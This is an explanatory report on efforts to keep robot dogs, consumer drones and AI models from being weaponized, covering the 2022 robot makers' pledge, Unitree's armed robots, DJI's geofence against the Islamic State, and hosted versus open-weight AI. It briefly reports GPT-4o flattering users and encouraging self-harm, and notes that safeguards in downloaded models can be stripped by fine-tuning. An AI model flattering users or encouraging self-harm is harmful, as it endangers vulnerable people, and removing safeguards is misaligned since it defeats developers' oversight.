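# Can developers stop their robots, drones and AI models from being turned into weapons?

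## What it means to arm a general-purpose product, and where a developer can intervene

Legged robots inspect industrial sites, small drones map farmland and film events, and AI models write software. Armies, armed groups and individuals also turn these general-purpose products into weapons. Many of the companies that make them have tried to prevent this with public pledges, licence terms, technical locks and refusals to sell. States also impose export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign countries or persons. How well these measures work depends mostly on what the developer still controls after selling or releasing the product, and on what alternatives the user has.

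Arms-control specialists call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that wider debates about technology also apply the term to any harmful secondary use the developer did not intend. It helps to keep the two senses separate because military use is not the same as misuse. A Ukrainian unit that arms a shop-bought drone against an invading army and a terrorist cell that arms the same model have both weaponized it, whether or not the use is justified.

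### Three forms of weaponization

Weaponization here means mounting weapons on a product that is on general sale, or using the product to build, guide or aim weapons. Most definitions are narrower. Six robot makers wrote of "adding weapons to robots" in an open letter reprinted in Crowe's *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (2022). The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) and Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in the field, studied drones held by armed groups. UNOCT's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) uses "weaponization" only for the changes a group makes to a drone it already has to make its attacks more effective.

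When most people picture an armed product, they think of a mounted weapon, such as a gun on a robot dog or an explosive under a camera drone. Mounting a weapon alters the product, so the maker can at least write a rule against it and look for signs of it. It may also be less common than people assume. Among the 21 states that answered UNOCT's questionnaire, few had observed actual weaponization, though several described efforts towards it.

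Those states most often reported scouting, which requires no alteration. Military planners divide an attack into steps called a "kill chain". *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, gives a common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Attackers fire weapons only in the "engage" step. An ordinary camera drone can help with most of the other steps while flying as its maker intended, and a rule against attaching weapons does not cover that use.

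With AI models, the user may never handle anything that looks like a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases from China, Russia and Yemen in which people used its model Claude for work on conventional arms. In four cases, users developed software for weapons or targeting; in the other two, they sought goods for defence customers or gathered intelligence on a foreign weapon. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, also lists weapons development as a misuse of civilian AI. Armed forces also use AI openly to support decisions. According to a United Nations document on military AI, states have tested or fielded systems that sort and analyse intelligence. The US and Chinese militaries have reportedly used Llama, a downloadable model from Meta.

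### From design to use

A product passes through several hands between design and use in combat, and each control applies at only some of these stages. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 similarly treats the life cycle of military AI as running from before design through sale and procurement to use (Argüello, 2026).

When designing a product, the developer decides what it can do and can build in a technical lock, a limit in the product or its connected service that blocks some uses without relying on anyone's cooperation. One example is a geofence, software that keeps a drone from flying in listed areas. When selling the product, the developer can ask who the customer is, refuse the sale, or attach a licence whose acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. The product may later pass to a new owner who has never dealt with the developer.

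| Control | Where it acts | How it is meant to work | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Design and sale | The company promises not to arm its products or help others to | Buyers and resellers have promised nothing |
| Licence terms | Sale, and on paper every later stage | A breach gives the developer grounds to cut off access or sue | Someone has to notice the breach and reach the offender |
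| Refusal to sell | Sale | The developer vets customers and rejects some | Resale, theft and smuggling |
| Technical lock | Modification and use | The product or service blocks certain uses | Users who defeat the lock, or whose use falls within its limits |
| Export control | Sale or resale across a border | The state withholds a licence | Domestic sales, smuggling and unlisted goods |

Developers can combine these measures. Righetti and Boulanin observe that a breach of licence terms can justify withholding software updates or blacklisting a customer, which gives the terms some practical force. They also warn that such self-imposed rules may be too weak in law to hold anyone to account. They say robotics has no specific rules on how to publish or share risky work, unlike nuclear and biological research, which are strictly regulated.

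The point of sale looks like the best place to intervene, and the UN survey partly supports this. Of the 21 states, 14 reported that armed groups bought or tried to buy commercial drones or parts. But 11 reported smuggling and other illicit trafficking, 10 reported illicit manufacture or modification, 8 reported supply by a foreign state, and 5 reported theft or loss from lawful owners. On average, a state reported 2.6 different routes. These figures count states, and only a few of them, so they cannot show how many drones travel by each route. They do show that an armed group refused a sale can often get drones another way.

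### What the developer still holds after release

Drones, downloadable AI models and models run on the developer's own servers all reach users through something like a sale, but how much control the developer keeps afterwards varies greatly.

A maker cannot take back a drone once a buyer has it, but the maker may still supply updates, run an app or hold the customer's account, and can withdraw these. Because a drone is a physical object, each additional one has to be made in a factory and transported to its user. This gives the maker or a customs service another chance to stop a drone even if they missed earlier ones.

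A developer has no such second chance with an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, can run it on their own computers and pass on perfect copies. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, users can switch off any filter outside the model and remove safeguards inside it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. The paper also notes that nobody can monitor all the copies in use or recall them.

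In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI gave up the ability to replace a model this way when it released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put downloads of that model from the platform Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

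Developers have the most control over a hosted model, which users reach over the internet. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. None of these controls works on a copy that someone has downloaded. The paper also lists benefits of downloading, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few large firms.

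Even a developer that hosts its own model can cut off a user's access, but it can't undo work the user has already finished. Anthropic banned the accounts of a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline and without Claude.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of release options, from models that users can reach only through a particular app, through models that outside software can call or that customers can fine-tune on the developer's systems, to weights that anyone can download. Releasing weights is irreversible, so much of a developer's influence over an open-weight model comes from deciding whether to release it and from any trial period of restricted access beforehand. After release, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk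 Management Framework* (2026), the main remaining opportunities to intervene lie with the platforms that distribute the weights and the firms that run them. Developers can mark weights so that investigators can later identify copies, though a determined user can defeat the marking with some effort. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, conclude that existing governance frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

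### What counts as prevention

If a control stops someone, that person may give up, lose time, pay more, or use something else. Calling all four outcomes "prevented" without saying which one occurred is misleading.

Authorities sometimes block exports outright. In May 2021, Philippine authorities halted an export of 117 boxes of servomotors, small motors for precise positioning, which were declared for use in robotics. Officials judged that the motors' specifications were higher than civilian work required and refused the licence, the first refusal under a new export law. The buyer may still have found the motors elsewhere.

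Making a weapon more expensive and difficult to build can be worthwhile in itself. UNOCT recounts an experiment in which a European civil aviation authority tried to buy parts on the open internet and assemble a large drone. The authority identified one component whose alternatives require far more money and skill. Controlling such a part might stop a small group, though it would not stop a state. Similarly, a delay of a few weeks can decide the outcome of a planned attack but make no difference to a ten-year missile programme.

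The hardest outcome to judge is substitution, in which a blocked user switches to another product that does the same job. One state told the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) that the drones attacking it no longer contained a single part made for drones. US export law has a formal test for substitution. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assesses "foreign availability", meaning whether buyers can get an item of comparable quality from non-US sources. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a national security control counts as "ineffective" if such items are available in sufficient quantity.

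A simple formula brings these pieces together. It is this report's own illustration and not an estimate from data:

share of attempts prevented = s × h × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of weaponization attempts that rely on the product, h is the chance that the control holds, and r is the share of blocked users who switch to a substitute. If s = 0.6, h = 0.5 and r = 0.8, then 60 out of 100 attempts rely on the product, and the control holds in 30 of those. Of the 30 blocked users, 24 switch to a substitute, so the control prevents 6 of the 100 attempts.

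With these numbers, a perfect control (h = 1) would prevent only 12%. Keeping h the same but cutting r from 0.8 to 0.4 would prevent 18%. A developer can raise h by building better locks or vetting customers more carefully. It has very little influence over r, which depends on what its competitors sell and what people can build for themselves. This is the main argument for rules that cover a whole industry or several countries.

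The formula leaves out delay and cost, and it treats a poor substitute as a perfect one, which matters for AI. When Anthropic tested models on simulated targeting and weapons tasks, the Chinese open-weight models performed worse than the best hosted ones but still showed worrying ability. A user who has to switch to one of them loses some capability, though perhaps not enough to abandon the project.

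The best-known measurement of r comes from terrorism research. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Criminologists, who call substitution "displacement", have been more hopeful. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the review found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where evaluators looked for it, and benefits spilling over to other places or crimes in 27 percent. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the gain. *A Situational Model of Displacement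 and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) applied this criminological approach to the metal detectors and stressed that displacement is "far from inevitable" and depends on the features of the crime.

The 26 percent is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared, not the share of offenders who switched, so it is not a value for r. Ordinary offenders also aren't a good model for everyone who arms a drone. Someone who straps a gun to a robot for an online video may well drop the idea when the robot becomes hard to get. But an army at war or a funded weapons programme has a fixed goal and will keep looking for ways to achieve it, so r is probably much higher there.

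### Why successes go unseen

The public evidence for filling in the formula covers failed controls better than successful ones. Viral videos of armed robots prompted the robot makers' letter of 2022, and investigators recover crashed drones and trace their parts. When a control works, a customer is refused and goes away, or reads the licence terms and never places the order, and usually nobody records it. The halted Philippine shipment is an unusual example of a recorded success.

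Even asking states directly may not fill the gap. UNOCT asked them about actual and attempted acquisition together, and they did not specify whether the attempts had succeeded, failed or encountered their own countermeasures.

A large number of failures is therefore weak evidence about the failure rate. In the worked example, 94 of 100 attempts go ahead. If the controls stopped ten times as many attempts, 40 would still go ahead, and a newspaper reader would see dozens of weaponized products in either case. A company can also overestimate its controls by counting the accounts it has closed or the orders it has refused, since 24 of the 30 blocked users in the example carry on with something else.

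The record is somewhat better for hosted models, because the provider can see attempts as they happen. Anthropic says that governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to have to reconstruct such work from recovered hardware and public sources. But the company chooses which cases to publish, says that those it has published "aren't typical misuse", and sees only what people do on its own service.

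Enders and Sandler could detect attackers switching from one kind of attack to another because they had counts of many kinds, including some that metal detectors could not affect. Righetti and Boulanin propose that roboticists systematically document real cases of dual-use and misuse. Such a register would still consist mostly of failures to prevent misuse unless manufacturers also added the orders they had turned down.

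## The robot makers' pledge of 2022

In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". The best known was Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the robot dog Spot. Agility Robotics, ANYbotics and Clearpath Robotics also build mobile robots, and Open Robotics develops free software that runs on many companies' robots. The sixth, Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou, China, sells robot dogs for a small fraction of Spot's price.

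The companies set up nothing to enforce the letter, so it is a good test of what a pledge can do by itself. Chinese state television has since shown a Unitree robot firing a rifle. The footage raises separate questions about whether Unitree broke the pledge, whether it checked its buyers, and whether the pledge changed what armies could get.

### What the companies promised

The full text of the pledge appears in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. The companies promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to "support others to do so". They can easily keep the promise about their own conduct, since a firm that sells inspection robots has no need to bolt a gun to one. The promise about other people is less clear, and the letter defines neither "support" nor "weaponize". A company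 that helped an arms maker fit a rifle mount would plainly be supporting weaponization. It is uncertain whether the same would be true of a company that sold a robot to a distributor, who sold it to an army, which then added the rifle.

The signatories wrote that they would "carefully review" customers' intended applications, but only "when possible", and each signatory decides for itself when that is. How much they can review depends on how they sell. A company that sells a few expensive machines directly to factories can ask each buyer what the robot is for. A company that sells through web shops and resellers may learn little more than a delivery address, and Open Robotics gives its software to anyone who downloads it.

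The companies also pledged to "explore the development of technological features" that might reduce the risk. A company can keep that promise by looking into the idea, even if it never adds such a feature to a product.

The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. They probably had bomb-disposal robots and military drones in mind, and were not giving permission to arm their own products. The remark fits the pledge's main concern, which was hobbyists. The letter refers to "a small number of people" who had publicized homemade armed robots, and Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, spoke in an accompanying statement of "makeshift efforts by individuals". Most of the later controversy, however, has been about armies.

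The signatories conceded that their commitment "alone is not enough" and asked policymakers to work with them to prohibit misuse. They also invited everyone else in robotics to pledge not to "build, authorize, support, or enable" the attachment of weapons. This promise is wider than their own, because a company can enable something without meaning to support it.

Nobody monitors compliance with the pledge. Signatories are not required to report an armed robot or a refused order. The pledge has no procedure for expelling a signatory and no penalty for breaking it, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation.

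### Ghost Robotics stayed out

Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia did not sign the letter. A year earlier, in October 2021, one of its robot dogs had appeared at a US Army trade show with a rifle on its back. The company's founder, Gavin Kenneally, had previously worked on walking robots at the University of Pennsylvania in a programme funded by the US Army, according to the Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026).

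Ghost Robotics did not join the pledge and suffered no visible harm from staying out. Martina reports that its first customer was the command that oversees the Navy SEALs, and that it has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots, which sell for more than $165,000 each. In 2024 a South Korean defence company paid $240 million for a 60 percent stake. The same year the US Army tested the company's robots armed with rifles during anti-drone exercises at a site in Saudi Arabia, according to OECD's *US Army Tests AI-Powered Armed Robot Dogs in Middle East* (2024).

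Yet most of those 1,000 robots went to military and government customers for surveillance and search, so even a maker that accepts weapons sells mainly unarmed machines. This makes it harder to credit the pledge when a signatory's robots are unarmed, since most would have been unarmed anyway.

### Where armed Unitree robots have appeared

Unitree has far more robots in circulation than Ghost Robotics. According to its filings, it sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025 alone, and its Go2 model costs about $1,600. With so many cheap robots in private hands, some were always likely to be fitted with weapons.

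The earliest prominent case came in August 2022, two months before the letter, when a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher appeared at a defence trade fair in Moscow. It wore a black suit, but observers noticed that it closely resembled Unitree's Go1. In South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, co-founder Chen Li said that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military applications. Unitree said it could not trace where the robot had come from, and blamed resellers. The episode predated the pledge, so it was not a breach. But when Unitree promised to review customers "when possible", it already knew that it lost track of robots once resellers had them.

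In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from buy-American rules to buy two Go2 robots, because it could not find enough US-made alternatives "of a satisfactory quality". Martina could not establish whether the purchase went ahead. Martina also reports that later that month US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 so that they could fire it remotely. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and corporate risk, dates the Marines' test to November.

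In May 2024 the Chinese army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), took two robot dogs to Golden Dragon, its annual exercise with Cambodia. They weigh about 15 and 50 kilograms, according to the defence publisher Janes. State television showed one with an automatic rifle on its back, and a soldier told viewers that such a robot could replace people in scouting and striking targets. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* points out that Unitree's brand name is clearly visible on the armed robot, which is strong evidence that Unitree made it. Kharon identifies the model as Unitree's B1.

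The Chinese military went further in April 2025 with a propaganda video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". According to Kharon, a robot with a rifle on its back hits a target, and a close-up shows the Go2 logo. Martina describes Chinese state television footage slightly differently, with Go2 robots appearing alongside troops while a modified robot from the same company's larger B1 series fires the rifle.

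In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of a military training exercise with two armed Unitree robot dogs. One carried a rifle and the other launched a rocket across an athletics field. State media said that students, teachers and a military training team had developed the demonstration together. This suggests that it takes little to arm one of these robots, since the people who did it were at a college rather than an arms factory.

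In August 2025, Unitree responded that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications (Sun, 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*).

The most recent case is much weaker. In June 2026 Chinese and Mongolian troops finished a joint exercise, Steppe Partner 2026, in China's Inner Mongolia region. CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) mentions armed "robotic wolves" in the live-fire part. *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, describes snipers moving into position under covering fire from drones and the same "wolves". Neither source names a manufacturer.

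TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* links the machine used in the drills to Unitree's new AS2-W. But the article cites Chinese military reports only for the claim that "similar robotic platforms" took part, and its headline wrongly places the drills in Mongolia. A more likely candidate is a "robot wolf" that the Chinese army was already using in 2025, which DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* traces to China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms manufacturer. That robot weighs about 70 kilograms and the AS2-W weighs 25, so clear footage might show which one was used. Until then, the drills should not be counted against Unitree.

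Fake videos are another reason for care. The German broadcaster DW traced a widely shared video of Unitree humanoid robots on an assault exercise to a user who had labelled it AI-generated entertainment. Someone later edited it to look like a report from Chinese military television.

### Did Unitree break its word?

No public evidence shows that Unitree has mounted a weapon or helped anyone else do so. Unitree says third parties made the changes, which fits the cases above, involving a Russian exhibitor, US Marines, Chinese soldiers and a college. Sun, who otherwise criticizes the arrangement, accepts that Unitree "isn't really lying".

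A company that broke the promise not to "support" others would leave different evidence, such as a contract with an army unit, custom parts for a weapon mount or engineers sent to a training ground. Kharon looked for such links and concluded that it remains unclear how the Chinese army got its robots. Unitree has said it does not sell to China's military, and it did not answer Kharon's questions about any agreements with the army.

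In *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a study of Chinese forces facing India, Younten (2026) writes that Unitree confirmed supplying army formations through universities with military links. Such an admission would nearly settle the case, but Younten gives only a secondary citation for it, and it contradicts the company's known statements, so it is not strong enough evidence for a verdict.

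It may also be hard to get the truth from Unitree itself. In March 2025 China introduced new rules on what people can publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that even if the company knows more about how the army uses its robots, it cannot disclose this "without breaking the law". A pledge that depends on reputation works only if outsiders can find out what happened, and Chinese law now makes that harder.

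By May 2024 Unitree had seen three countries with armed robots that were either its own or close lookalikes. It could have named the reseller, cut off a customer or announced a technical lock, but in public it only denied responsibility. The letter did not require more, so not announcing any such step wasn't a breach either, but it suggests that the company did not take the promise very seriously.

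### Did Unitree check its buyers?

The evidence on customer review is more damaging. Kharon examined Chinese procurement data from 2018 to May 2025, along with official documents and company filings, and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five are on US or Canadian export control lists.

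Two of the buyers, Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics, belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group Beijing has designated to supply the defence industry with people and research. The US government had put the Harbin institute on a trade blacklist in 2020 over Chinese missile programmes. Unitree could have learned all of this without the help of investigators.

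The most telling purchase came from North University of China, which has a long record of weapons research for the army. Documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, list the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". The phrase may refer to a field of study rather than a plan to arm the robot, and Kharon does not show that anyone at Unitree read the documents. Even so, a seller carefully reviewing intended applications should have asked this customer what it wanted the robot for.

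These findings have limits. Kharon's records begin more than four years before the pledge, and its count of eight does not separate customers who bought before the pledge from those who bought after it. Universities with defence licences also do plenty of civilian work. Tongji University, which has bid for army contracts, bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products in March 2025 and said they were for research and student training, which may well be true. No record connects a particular university robot to a particular exercise. Kharon documents a route by which robots could reach the army, and little sign that the seller was monitoring it.

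According to Sun, a Chinese company might have little reason to watch how its robots are used, because the state draws successful firms towards the military without ordering them to supply it. China's industry ministry named Unitree a "Little Giant", a status that brings lower taxes, subsidized finance and access to public procurement. The city of Hangzhou then chose it as one of six companies to favour. Unitree's share prospectus lists tax benefits of 75.9 million yuan, about $10.6 million, for the first nine months of 2025.

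Research and education customers supplied 73.6 percent of Unitree's revenue from humanoid robots in those nine months, and government policy pushes Chinese universities to take part in defence research. In November 2025 the ministry appointed Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, vice-chair of a national committee on standards for humanoid robots, whose members include a research institute of a defence electronics conglomerate. In each case the firm accepts an ordinary commercial advantage, and nobody has to ask it to arm its robots.

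This is a plausible account of incentives, and it explains how Unitree could tell the truth about its own conduct while its robots were used in war games. But part of the argument is weak. Sun found no mention of defence in the 364-page prospectus and writes that "the absence is itself the evidence", but a company with no military business would also leave defence out. The Marines' rocket launcher and the robot in Moscow can be explained without Chinese industrial policy, since both required only a cheap product and a reseller. This suggests that Unitree would have had much the same trouble if it were based in another country.

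There are the same doubts about how Unitree vets customers outside China. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026), Boston Dynamics' general counsel told a US congressional subcommittee that a flamethrower-carrying robot dog sold by the company Throwflame is "obviously a white-labelled Unitree robot", meaning a Unitree machine under another brand. Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree and wanted government help against Chinese rivals. But if Fiorillo is right, Throwflame is openly selling a signatory's robot with a flamethrower attached, and Unitree could find this out by looking at an online shop.

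### The Pentagon's list

The US government has responded to Unitree through Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, which requires the Pentagon to list Chinese companies with military ties that operate in the United States. Sun writes that the Pentagon added Unitree to this list in February 2026. The listing did not take effect.

On 13 February the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, posted a new version of the list. About an hour later a "withdrawn" notice replaced it, The Jerusalem Post reported. The editors said only that an agency had requested the withdrawal by letter, according to Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026). The Pentagon issued a substantially similar list on 8 June, and the main difference that WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) identifies concerns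 two makers of memory chips. The June list names 188 companies and Unitree is among the additions, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026), so Unitree's designation dates from June.

The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* explains that from 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts directly with companies on the list, and that a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later. The listing is not a sanction, and ten weeks after it Unitree was about to start trading on the Shanghai stock exchange, at a value of around $9 billion.

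This measure restrains American customers. It makes it harder for US forces to buy another Go1 and put a rocket launcher on it, but it doesn't stop a Chinese university from buying one. In July 2026, US regulators announced an import ban on future foreign-made models, which has the same limitation. Both measures restrict robots according to who made them, whereas the signatories had asked for a law against misusing robots, whoever makes them.

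### Boston Dynamics and its contracts

Boston Dynamics has put its promise into its terms of sale, which forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to enable weapons. Unlike the open letter, these terms bind the buyer.

In the best-known case of an armed Spot, the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a robot it had bought and let people steer it around a gallery over the internet in February 2021. Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the project. No footage appears to have surfaced of a Spot firing a live weapon beside soldiers, as Unitree's robots have done. It is not publicly known how often Boston Dynamics has turned down or cut off a customer, so the absence of such footage could reflect good enforcement or a lack of interest from people who want to arm a robot.

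Price is probably a large part of the explanation. Kharon puts Spot at $75,000 and Unitree's robots at less than $3,000. Few people will risk a $75,000 machine on a stunt, and a company selling at that price has the opportunity and the money to talk to its buyers. An army testing an armed robot dog may well break it, so it has good reason to start with the cheaper one.

Boston Dynamics sells robots to military customers. Fiorillo told Congress that US and allied military agencies use them to deal with improvised explosives, guard sensitive areas and enter dangerous spaces. The Dutch defence ministry has a contract for Spot. Fiorillo also called advanced mobile robots "dual-use" and said that agile machines like these will eventually be useful on the battlefield. None of this conflicts with the pledge, which concerns weapons rather than customers. Despite these sales, Boston Dynamics has a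 better record on mounted weapons than the signatory that says it does not sell to its own country's military.

Strict terms may also drive away customers. Fiorillo said that Spot dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, until cheaper Chinese machines that buyers considered "good enough" flooded it, a change Fiorillo blames on price and subsidies, not the pledge. Whatever the cause, as buyers move from a seller that can vet them to one that sells through resellers, a smaller share of the world's robot dogs is sold with any effective check on the customer.

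### Did the pledge change what armies could get?

The 2022 pledge almost certainly did not do much to slow the Chinese and US armies in arming robots. The six companies that signed it could promise to restrict their own products, but they did not control the knowledge needed to build other robots.

Much of that knowledge was public, and armed forces had paid for it. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to work on robotics. Martina reports that in 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got rid of heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the robots' legs, which made them better at sensing and responding to the ground. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built on this with a small robot called Mini Cheetah. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, published a thesis describing its actuators,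 the motor units that move the legs. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies online.

Unitree's founder cited the American research in a 2016 master's thesis and named defence as a possible use of the work. Katz says the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors and other main parts independently. Martina stresses that the company did nothing underhanded, since the researchers had published their findings for others to use. So a signatory of the pledge and the best-known company outside it both drew on research that the US Army had funded, and a third company could do the same.

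Chinese organisations have shown armed four-legged robots since the 2022 pledge. In November 2024 the Chinese army invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone filled the order (*DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*). China South Industries showed its robot wolf the same year. The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025) reports that by August 2025 Chinese state television was presenting gun-carrying robot wolves as an upgrade on earlier robot dogs. Army Recognition's *China Converts Robotic Dog into 4-Missile Autonomous Anti-Tank System* describes a four-legged robot with four anti-tank missiles that a Chinese state-linked manufacturer displayed at an arms fair in Saudi Arabia in 2026.

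Buyers elsewhere have choices too. According to Janes, the company Nexwise offers a robot with a modular platform that can carry weapon systems, and has demonstrated it to Malaysian officials. In October 2025 the Australian firm Skyborne Technologies launched a robot dog that fires grenades (Business Standard, *Power arcade*, 2025). For a government that wants an armed robot dog today, r in the previous section's formula (the share of blocked users who switch to something else) is close to 1.

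It may have been lower in 2022. Before these purpose-built machines were available, a cheap civilian robot let soldiers test what an armed one was good for without funding a development programme. If Unitree had kept its robots away from military users in those years, the Chinese army might have had to wait, or pay much more, to run the same experiments. Nobody has measured such a delay, and it would not have affected anyone's fighting strength much, since analysts told Kharon in 2025 that robot dogs still had limited use on the battlefield.

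Unitree's robots remain in military service alongside purpose-built weapons. Younten, relying on Chinese state media and army social media accounts, finds that Chinese units near the Indian border have used modified Go2s since 2024, mostly to carry supplies and to scout, while the robot wolves carry the guns. The two were used together in a drill in southern Xinjiang in March 2025. Other armies seem to want unarmed robots for similar support. In February 2026, Emirati and Azerbaijani soldiers cleared buildings with at least five robots that Janes said looked identical to Unitree's B2. The pledge, like any rule against mounted weapons, does not cover scouting.

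## Locks in drones, and connected services that can be switched off

The robot makers who signed the 2022 pledge promised only to explore technical features that might make weaponization less likely. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, had already introduced two such features, a geofence in 2013 and a system for identifying drones in flight in 2017. But a drone's owner may have the time and skill to remove a lock built into it.

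SpaceX is in a stronger position with Starlink, its satellite internet service. A Starlink terminal is useless without the network, so SpaceX can disconnect a user years after selling the terminal. When it disconnected Russian forces in Ukraine in February 2026, they lost a capability within days and could not quickly replace it. SpaceX has also limited use of the service by Ukraine's army, which depends on it.

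### How DJI's geofence worked

A geofenced drone stores a map of restricted areas and compares it with its position from satellite navigation. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that DJI drones would not take off inside restricted zones. A drone that reached the edge of a zone from outside slowed down and hovered. If it got in anyway, it landed by itself, and the pilot could move it only sideways. In other zones, the pilot only received a warning and could click through it.

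People with a good reason to fly in a closed zone could ask DJI to open it. According to Vice's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS*, DJI employees reviewed requests individually, which could take several days.

DJI designed these restrictions with careless hobbyists in mind. In 2015, it closed the area around Washington, D.C. to its drones after a series of incidents, including the crash of a Phantom on the White House grounds. No regulator required the geofence, and DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg told Vice that some people had bought other brands because they did not want a system telling them where they could fly. He also called the geofence "an advisory system" and said DJI had never designed it to enforce anything.

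A geofence restricts a drone based on its location, regardless of who is flying it. This is good enough around an airport, where hardly anyone should be flying a drone. But in a war, both armies may be flying drones over the same few kilometres, along with reporters and rescue workers. A geofence also depends on the drone's owner, who must go online to update the map before a new zone takes effect.

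### The Islamic State and the no-fly zone of 2017

DJI first tried to use its geofence against an armed group in Iraq and Syria. In a video released in August 2014, the Islamic State revealed that it was using DJI's Phantom drone (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2016). The group used drones to scout and film before it armed them. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes a rapid shift to armed drones. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. Three months later, the group released a propaganda video of small drones dropping munitions on vehicles and people with fair accuracy.

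An American general said that the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt" on one day in early 2017, when 70 drones flew within 24 hours. Military officials believed the drone attacks killed more than a dozen people in all. Many more were injured. One surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that at least ten people hurt by drones were arriving at the hospital every day.

DJI then closed most of both countries to its drones. IBTimes UK reports that the new no-fly zones appeared in DJI's software between 25 and 27 February 2017, around the time of an offensive against the Islamic State in Mosul. Lisberg would not tell Vice whether a government had asked for them.

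If the zones had worked well, attacks should have dropped soon afterwards. But Rassler places the peak of the threat in the spring of 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month. The press reports Rassler cites for that rate date from February, before DJI had added the zones, which weakens this evidence against the geofence. Stronger evidence comes from a June report in which a soldier near Raqqa, in Syria, told French journalists that drones were attacking the unit 15 or 16 times a day. By September, reported sightings of the group's drones had fallen to seven for the month.

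That decline probably had little to do with DJI. Over the summer, American airstrikes destroyed several of the group's drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders said to be responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. Rassler reports that the strikes were believed to be effective, at least in the short term. The Islamic State was also losing the cities where it had built its workshops.

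The group also built its own aircraft, which DJI's geofence could not affect, and bought drones and related parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Its fighters reportedly found ways around the geofence over Mosul too, though Rassler doubts how well these worked. Nobody has shown that the geofence grounded any drones, though it may have stopped some, especially those of less skilled operators.

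In May 2017 DJI announced a stricter measure that would require owners to activate their drones through a DJI account. An unactivated drone would lose its live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away and 30 metres up. These limits would apply wherever the drone was and make it nearly useless for scouting as well as bombing.

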